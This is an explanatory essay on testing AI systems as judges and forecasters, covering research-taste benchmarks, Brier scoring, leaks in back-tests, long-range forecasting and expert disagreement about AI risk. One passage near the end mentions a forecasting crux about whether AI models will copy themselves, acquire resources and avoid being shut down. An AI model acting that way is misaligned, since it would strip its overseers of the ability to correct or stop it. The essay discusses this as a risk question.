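This failure came more from the choice of problems than from verifiable rewards themselves. Yin and colleagues also tried a mixture in which a program scored the mathematics half of the prompts and the reward model scored the chat half. Compared with using the reward model throughout, this raised the MATH500 score from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 54.0% to 46.5%. They did not retrain the judge in either experiment, so the results don't show whether practice on checkable tasks would improve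 its verdicts on open-ended ones.

### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research combines several kinds of question. Suppose a funder must choose between two proposals for making AI systems safer. Whether a proposed technique works on today's models is a costly question, which an experiment could settle. Whether it will work on the models of 2030 is a delayed question if people agree now on how to test it. Researchers may dispute whether today's models are a fair comparison for more capable ones, which makes some forecasts contested. How to weigh an important long shot against a modest project that will probably succeed is a value question.

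In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) directly tested language models as judges on choices of this sort, by counting how often a model preferred the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks that current safety tests would miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

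Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. When the researcher being checked reported strong confidence, they matched 59% of the time before discussion and 68% afterwards. Agreement was therefore high only after discussion and when that researcher felt sure.

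The final benchmark contains only the clearest cases, pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. With a limit on how often the same proposal could appear, this left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew ratings at random from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These ratings favoured the same proposal as the first researcher's 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

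The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, narrowly above chance. No other model's score was distinguishable from guessing, and the lowest was about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark is of little use for ranking the models. Fable 5 improved with more time to reason, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that were near chance at predicting the researchers' preferences, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, as Baig and colleagues point out.

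### Why the models' scores are hard to interpret

Part of Fable 5's shortfall came from using a different criterion than the researchers. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often chose on that basis anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 pairs that shared a question, well below chance. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

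A funder who wanted an answer to a particular question might reasonably prefer the models' criterion. A low score on those pairs shows that the models did not follow the researchers' standard, but they may still have understood the research well. Their sensitivity to order is harder to excuse. Swapping two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and the more sensitive models tended to score lower.

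The comparison between models and researchers also favours the researchers. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had talked over their judgements while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, but thought a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. Another reader estimated that each researcher had spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

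### Research with a measurable result

AI systems look much more capable when researchers can measure success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well systems that do research, not judges, choose experiments. The model receives a research problem, designs experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and draws conclusions from the results. By this measure, a model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's experimental taste. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

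A leading model can beat experts at designing experiments when it gets feedback from the results, but even the best model did barely better than chance at predicting which proposal an expert would prefer. We would expect this difference if skill on checkable research carried over poorly, but the two studies can't establish that, because they gave the models different tasks and neither measured the same judge before and after training on checkable research. *TasteVal* also fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test judgment about which problem deserves attention.

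In the LessWrong discussion, the creator of *TASTE* expected models to improve by default at checkable research, such as work in which automated researchers mitigate alignment failures, because benchmarks with a clear measure are easier to build. The creator was unsure how far this skill would generalise to research that is hard to verify. The creator also did not expect training towards one hard-to-verify benchmark to transfer very well to others. This was an inference from the general state of AI rather than a measurement, since models would probably be much stronger already if such training transferred well.

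Baig and colleagues propose their benchmark as a held-out test for methods of improving research judgement. A developer could measure transfer by training a judge to predict experimental results and comparing its benchmark scores before and after. With only 92 pairs, however, a gain of a few points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Quality or shared opinion

If experts agree 77% of the time, it is tempting to conclude that they can usually recognise the better proposal. This depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

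q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. If a judge's mistakes were also independent of the experts', one that matched 60% of the labels would be right about 64% of the time.

Now suppose the experts share a mistaken theory that makes them all choose the worse proposal in 20 of every 100 pairs. They agree on every one of these, so to keep overall agreement at 77%, each expert must be right on about 83% of the other 80. A perfect judge would then match only 66% of the labels. It would appear worse than the experts, who match each other 77% of the time, even though it never made a mistake. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

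The judgements in *TASTE* may well reflect shared opinion. All ten researchers came from two organisations, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers' views may not represent the field. Selecting confident judgements removes many careless ones, but it could also favour opinions that people in the same circle rarely question. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier labels, the models' explanations often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. A judge could raise its score this way without getting better at recognising good research.

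The recorded discussions suggest that the labels measure more than fashion. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause, and about 37% came from misreading, unclear text, ambiguity about how well a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. Careful conversation can fix many of these problems, which should bring a label closer to the merits of the proposal.

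Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of these, while others depend on how future AI systems behave. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. More evidence may not resolve these disagreements, just as it may not resolve those between people who apply different moral standards to an animal experiment. The remaining 19% had other causes.

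Other benchmarks use larger groups of people or a narrower criterion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell which of 1,099 machine-learning proposals have a sound method. The proposals are reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference, and the labels are the reviewers' soundness scores. Soundness is easier to define than overall merit, but the labels are still opinions. The reviewers had also read the full papers, so their scores may reflect results that a judge couldn't know from the proposal.

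*TastyBench* instead ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how many citations each received per month in its first 15 months. A judge compares the papers' approaches in pairs, and the test measures how closely the resulting ranking matches the citation ranking. Citations reflect the behaviour of many researchers over time rather than the first impressions of ten. But researchers also cite papers because a topic is popular or a method is easy to use. The 38 papers came from a pool with at least 20 citations each, so this is also a weak test of whether a judge can recognise work that the field ignored.

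A funder could get better evidence by paying for both projects in a sample of pairs and comparing the results with the experts' predictions. This would test how well the experts' labels predict which projects work. If the experts' favourites produced the promised results no more often than the other proposals, a judge trained to agree with the experts would have learned mainly their opinions. But two experts who predicted every result correctly could still disagree about which project was worth the money.

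## Back-tests on forecasts that have since been settled

A tester can get labels for delayed questions without waiting by running a *back-test*, which asks a judge to forecast past outcomes that the tester knows but withholds. For example, trials that enrolled their first patients in 2011 now have fifteen-year results. The tester can show the judge only the evidence that doctors had in 2011, ask for the chance that each treatment would improve survival, and compare the answers with what happened. The labels come from events, so the judge can't score well just by agreeing with someone.

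Most of the back-tests below use questions about politics, sport and business rather than medicine. In each, a language model estimates the probability of an event, which is nearly what a judge does when it scores another system's claim that the event will happen.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a judge gives each of five old treatments a 70% chance of success and each of another five a 20% chance. Four of the first five worked, and so did one of the second five. The Brier score averages the squared errors. In the first group, each success adds 0.09 and the failure adds 0.49. In the second, the success adds 0.64 and each failure adds 0.04. The total is 1.65, so the score over ten forecasts is 0.165. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

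Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, split this score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of such forecasts that came true. The 20% forecasts came true 20% of the time, but the 70% forecasts came true 80% of the time, which contributes ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The remaining 0.16 is refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. It would be zero if the forecasts in each group either all came true or all failed. Studies of language models more often report *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps without squaring them and is 0.05 here.

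A Brier score means little without a comparison. If only one treatment in ten works, a judge can score 0.09 by giving every treatment a 10% chance of working, without reading about any of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a constant forecast equal to the *base rate*, the overall share of events that happen.

Calibration can also mislead on its own. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else, looks worse calibrated but is more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

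### Training on settled questions

People on the prediction market Polymarket trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the squared difference between the model's forecast and the outcome. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

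A standard training method made the model overconfident. The method samples several answers to a question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and two sampled forecasts say 90% and 100%. The bolder forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so it does worse on average. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so training favors the bolder forecast, which scores higher nine times out of ten. With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% when the researchers dropped the division.

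In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 generated questions that took between a few days and several weeks to settle. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Small model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
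| Polymarket | Small model, trained, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Generated | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Generated | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
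| Generated | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Polymarket questions, training closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Combining seven forecasts may account for some of this gain, since the best model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. In the 2026 experiment, taking the median of seven untrained forecasts barely helped on the Metaculus questions and slightly hurt on the generated ones, so averaging can't explain the improvement from training there. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size.

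*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a similar gain for a small model that searches for its own evidence. After training on about 2,100 questions, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its headline score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). But forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, so neither model's forecasts were very informative about those questions. The advantage from training was concentrated in 104 questions on which the market price was between 30% and 70%.

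Outcomes are also noisy labels. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and training then rewards the reasoning that called it likely. Xu and colleagues warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes. Using many questions reduces this problem, but the outcome of each question is still a noisy label.

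### Whether mathematics alone would help

These experiments trained models on forecasts and tested them on later forecasts, so they don't show whether skill in mathematics carries over. Qwen3-32B's score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, offers only a hint. The model had already learned to reason at length, which developers teach largely with mathematics and code, and that training was not enough to make it a good forecaster. But it may have been even worse before the training, so the score doesn't measure transfer.

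Training on mathematics can damage calibration, which forecasting needs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a reward for right answers alone doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. Xu and colleagues report that adding a Brier score to the reward improves both. Even with that change, training on mathematics would give a judge no practice at allowing for unpredictable events.

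General ability seems to help with forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated world and found a correlation of 0.48 between their forecasting performance and their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. But more capable models usually differ in size and general knowledge as well as in mathematical ability, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of mathematics. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on mathematics, settled forecasts or both, then score the copies and the original on the same later events.

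### AI systems against expert forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares AI systems with them on questions that are still open when the systems answer, which prevents most of the leaks that affect back-tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

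The superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed baseline. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' firm and has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation.

Another difficulty is that forecasters receive the market price with the benchmark's prediction-market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that reliably beat this price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by repeating the price it was given.

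Live tournaments show similar results without the old baseline. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

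In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which humans can also enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the cup only covers events up to four months ahead and that its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. So the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary short-range questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that tests about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

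### How a back-test can go wrong

A forecaster in a back-test must not know what happened next, but search results can reveal it even when they are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and limited the results to the months before the announcement. The search engine still returned a page that mentioned the prize, because the page carried an earlier date. Even correctly dated results can give hints. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

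The model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff date, so it is safest to test it only on events after its release. In a comparison by its developers, one AI forecasting system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111 on two sets of questions that had already settled. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of the system's search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the claim that the system matched superforecasters contradicted the live leaderboards of the time.

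In a back-test, a forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it settled early. Suppose a tester in January 2024 collects questions that already have answers, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If no war had broken out, the question would still be open, so a forecaster who knows how the tester chose the questions can answer yes without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another had this kind of flaw.

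A set of medical trials could have the same flaw. If a tester includes treatments from 2020 whose fifteen-year question is already settled, the set will contain only treatments with dramatic early results. The tester can avoid this by using a question only if every possible answer to it could be known by now. Turtel and colleagues did something close to this in 2025 by limiting their test to questions whose original closing date had passed.

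Writing questions after the events creates another bias, because news reports cover what happened much more than what didn't. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so its wording suggests the answer.

In 2024, many questions about the following year had correlated outcomes because they depended on who would win the US presidential election. Suppose 100 questions depend on it entirely and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes one candidate will win and answers every question with 90% or 10%. The gambler scores 0.01 if that guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, which averages 0.41, but has an even chance of topping the leaderboard.

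This also limits how much a model can learn from a large training set. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* date from July 2024 to January 2025, a period with only one US presidential election. Thousands of questions from those months may provide far fewer independent examples. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

### From weeks to decades

Even a leak-free back-test over a few weeks is weak evidence of how well a model can answer a fifteen-year question. Training in date order prevents some leaks but makes this problem worse. By the time the model forecasts an event in March, it has already learned from outcomes up to February, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts.

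Within these short ranges, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that forecasts by both models and markets generally became more accurate as the event approached. In *TimeSeek* (2026), four of ten models with web search beat the market price soon after trading opened, but all ten did worse than the price just before trading closed. The early results don't show that the models are better at long horizons, because few people may have traded in the early markets, which would have made the price easier to beat.

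*ForecastBench-Sim* uses a simulated world that runs in turns, so longer-range forecasts can be settled without a long wait. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, with a peak of 0.287 in between. The models made almost no mistakes about the current state of the world, so misreading the reports doesn't explain why their forecasts got worse.

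The best evidence on forecasts that span actual decades comes from human forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and by 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share of events that happened | Brier score of a base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
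|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores were worse for forecasts that looked further ahead, partly because more of the events had happened by the later dates, so there was more to predict. The base-rate column allows for this, though it is a demanding comparison because nobody in 1997 could have known how many borders would change by 2022. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate error at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base-rate error after 25 years.

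Long-range skill is therefore possible, at least for some slow-moving subjects, but the evidence is thin. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had chosen subjects that gave the forecasters a fair chance. All the nuclear successes, and thus the experts' advantage, came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Those outcomes weren't fully independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year.

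### Growing uncertainty and a changed world

A judge usually has less information about 2041 than about 2027, so its Brier score will be worse for the later date. It can still be well calibrated if it moves its forecasts towards the base rate. On the border questions, the experts' average Brier score over all three horizons was 0.097, and poor calibration accounted for only 0.002 of it. Nearly all of their error came from being unable to tell which borders would change.

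The models in the simulation were probably badly calibrated as well as uncertain. Their average scores were 0.264 and 0.287, whereas a calibrated forecaster averages 0.25 at worst, which is the score for giving the most uncertain forecast, 50%, every time.

A judge that is well calibrated on old cases can be poorly calibrated on new ones if the success rate changes. Suppose 40% of past treatments worked, and the judge has learned to say 40% when it can't tell them apart. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. Then researchers turn to a harder group of diseases, and only 10% of new treatments work. If the judge still says 40%, its calibration is off by 30 points, yet its Brier score improves to 0.18, because a 40% forecast is penalized less when a treatment fails than when it works, and more treatments now fail. A tester who watched only the Brier score would wrongly conclude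 that the judge had improved.

The divergence term of the domain-adaptation bound might not reveal such a change. The judge can allow for one by making less extreme forecasts, but it can't learn from old cases how much less extreme they should be.

The usual forecasting method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly for AI. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

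Some experts think nothing is wrong with the method. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so several years of low forecasts could come from one piece of bad luck, and a 5% event should happen one time in twenty. We can't tell from a single run of history whether the cause was a flawed method or bad luck.

A period in which the forecast event doesn't happen can also hide a weakness in the forecasts. The nuclear experts in Tetlock and colleagues' study gave nuclear war lower odds than the non-experts did, and they scored better because no war came. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 compared to the non-experts' 0.73.

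### Signals that arrive before the outcome

While waiting for an outcome, a tester can check whether a judge's forecasts contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules that include these four, applied here to a new treatment:

- *Negation*: the chance that it improves survival and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- *Paraphrase*: the same question in other words must get the same answer.
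- *Consequence*: a large improvement can't be more likely than an improvement of any size.
- *And/or*: the chances of two events must add up to the chance of at least one plus the chance of both. If longer survival has a 50% chance, fewer hospital stays have a 40% chance, and at least one of them has a 60% chance, the chance of both must be 30%.

These checks don't require knowing the outcome, so a tester can run thousands of them on a question about 2041. Practice in mathematics is also most likely to help here. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, although they still sometimes misapply probability.

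Another check compares different horizons. If a risk is *f* in each year and the years are independent, the risk over *T* years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of nuclear war each year should give about a 63% chance of one within a century. Unlike the other rules, this one applies only if the yearly risk stays constant, so a judge can break it for a good reason, such as a side effect that appears only after ten years.

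Forecasts can satisfy all of these rules and still be wrong. A forecaster in 1988 could have given every country on the list a 0% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years and a 100% chance of not doing so. Those forecasts would have passed every consistency check, but India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to test weapons. Tetlock and colleagues included this forecast of no change as a baseline, and over 25 years it scored 0.12, worse than the experts' 0.05.

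*Intermediate outcomes* provide some real-world evidence before the final result is known. For a treatment's effect on fifteen-year survival, the obvious one is survival after five years. Old trials can show how often the five-year and final results agreed in direction. But suppose 80% of treated patients and 70% of the others are alive after five years, and 50% of both groups are alive after fifteen. The treatment postponed some deaths but didn't improve fifteen-year survival, so training a judge on the five-year result would reward the wrong forecast.

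Market prices can also serve as an early label. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training small models on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions, treating those prices as the true probabilities. The models significantly outperformed a larger one, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Training on prices removes the wait for outcomes, but the labels include the market's errors, and there may be no market for a question such as what effect a new drug will have after fifteen years.

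A good record on early outcomes may not help us choose between long-range forecasts. In 1997, the nuclear experts forecast nuclear war over 10 and 25 years better than the non-experts did. But the two groups gave almost the same probability for the next century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes the estimate.

### The fifteen-year treatment

A judge could have an excellent record on questions that settle within months, such as the result of last spring's trial. To test its forecasts over fifteen years, we could give it trials from 2011, but it has probably read their results. Testers can't yet avoid this by using only trials that began after the model's release, because no current model is fifteen years old. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI before asking it to forecast. Developers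 could approximate this by training a model only on text from before 2011, though it would have less to learn from and might not resemble the judge they want to use.

A back-test also needs enough old trials to reveal overconfidence. Suppose a judge gives each of ten treatments a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. There is a 17% chance that at least seven will succeed, which would make the judge look well calibrated or even too cautious. With 50 treatments, the chance that at least 35 will succeed is only about 0.3%. If many of the trials tested similar drugs, the tester needs more of them, because their results are correlated.

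A live test avoids the leaks but takes longer. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores a model's forecasts, and trains the model when the answers arrive. The same system could work for medicine, but with far fewer questions and much longer waits. A live test also requires someone to keep measuring the outcomes that were forecast. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that the data needed to check them may no longer be reliable or available when they come due.

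The trial's doctors can guard against this by deciding now who will keep the records. At the same time, the judge can record its probabilities for survival after five, ten and fifteen years. The five-year forecast can be scored in 2031, and the fifteen-year forecast, which is the one that matters, in 2041.

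## Expert panels and contested forecasts

In 2041, the doctors can score the judge's forecast for the new treatment together with its forecasts for many other trials. There is no similar set of forecasts to score with the one about AI and unemployment. Suppose two economists have read the same statistics. One compares AI with electricity and gives a 1% chance that it will push unemployment above 10% by 2035. The other compares AI with the mechanical loom and gives a 10% chance. The single outcome in 2035 will probably do little to show which economist was right, even if everyone agrees on what AI caused.

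### How little one outcome shows

An outcome shifts the odds towards whichever economist gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. The first economist gave a 1% chance that AI would push unemployment above 10%, and the second gave a 10% chance. If it does, the odds shift tenfold towards the second. Both expect that it won't, and in that case the odds shift towards the first by a factor of only 1.1, the ratio of 99% to 90%. An observer who had trusted them equally would then be 52% confident in the first.

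The average logarithm of this ratio measures how much evidence to expect from each event, in units called nats. If 10% is the right figure, one event yields on average

0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.14 nats

If 1% is right, it yields

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.90) ≈ 0.07 nats

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence. An observer who starts undecided would therefore need about 21 events if the second economist is right and about 42 if the first is.

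The events also have to be independent. Unemployment figures from 42 countries in 2035 wouldn't be enough, because the same AI systems will probably reach all of them. For a medical treatment, a tester can find dozens of old trials that most doctors accept as comparable, but the economists disagree about whether any old case is comparable with AI.

### Four months of argument

When outcomes are so scarce, informed people might still settle such a dispute by discussing it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future: experts on the threats, and superforecasters with good records over short periods.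 The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The experts and superforecasters differed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

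Waiting won't help much with the extinction forecasts either. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score them. If it doesn't, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.03, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%.

### Whether near-term accuracy helps

We could instead see who forecasts better on questions that settle soon, and trust their forecasts for 2100. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat simple rules such as predicting no change.

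The two groups had similar scores overall, but the results differed greatly between subjects. AI progressed faster than both groups expected, though the experts' forecasts were closer. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
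| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

One burst of progress in language models probably explains all four of these results, so together they could be as weak as evidence from a single result. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

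The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have expected faster change in general, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on green technology, but there are too few questions to confirm that.

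The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so knowing who had done well so far gave little reason to prefer either side's view of 2100. The institute could have missed a modest relationship, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. But a developer who picks a judge for its record on near-term questions has no evidence from this tournament that its long-range estimates will be any better.

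### What would change people's minds

Rosenberg and colleagues followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts concerned about it. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

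The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Participants in some other adversarial collaborations change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

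Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely. Asked whether AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Because the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are less relevant.

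Much of the dispute was about timing. The two groups' median forecasts were 30% and 40% for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The crux that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

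Even this crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, for the typical pair of opponents. The concerned participant in that pair started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% if the answer was yes and 19.4% if it was no. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. A yes would widen the gap, and the pair expected it to narrow only because they thought a no was more likely.

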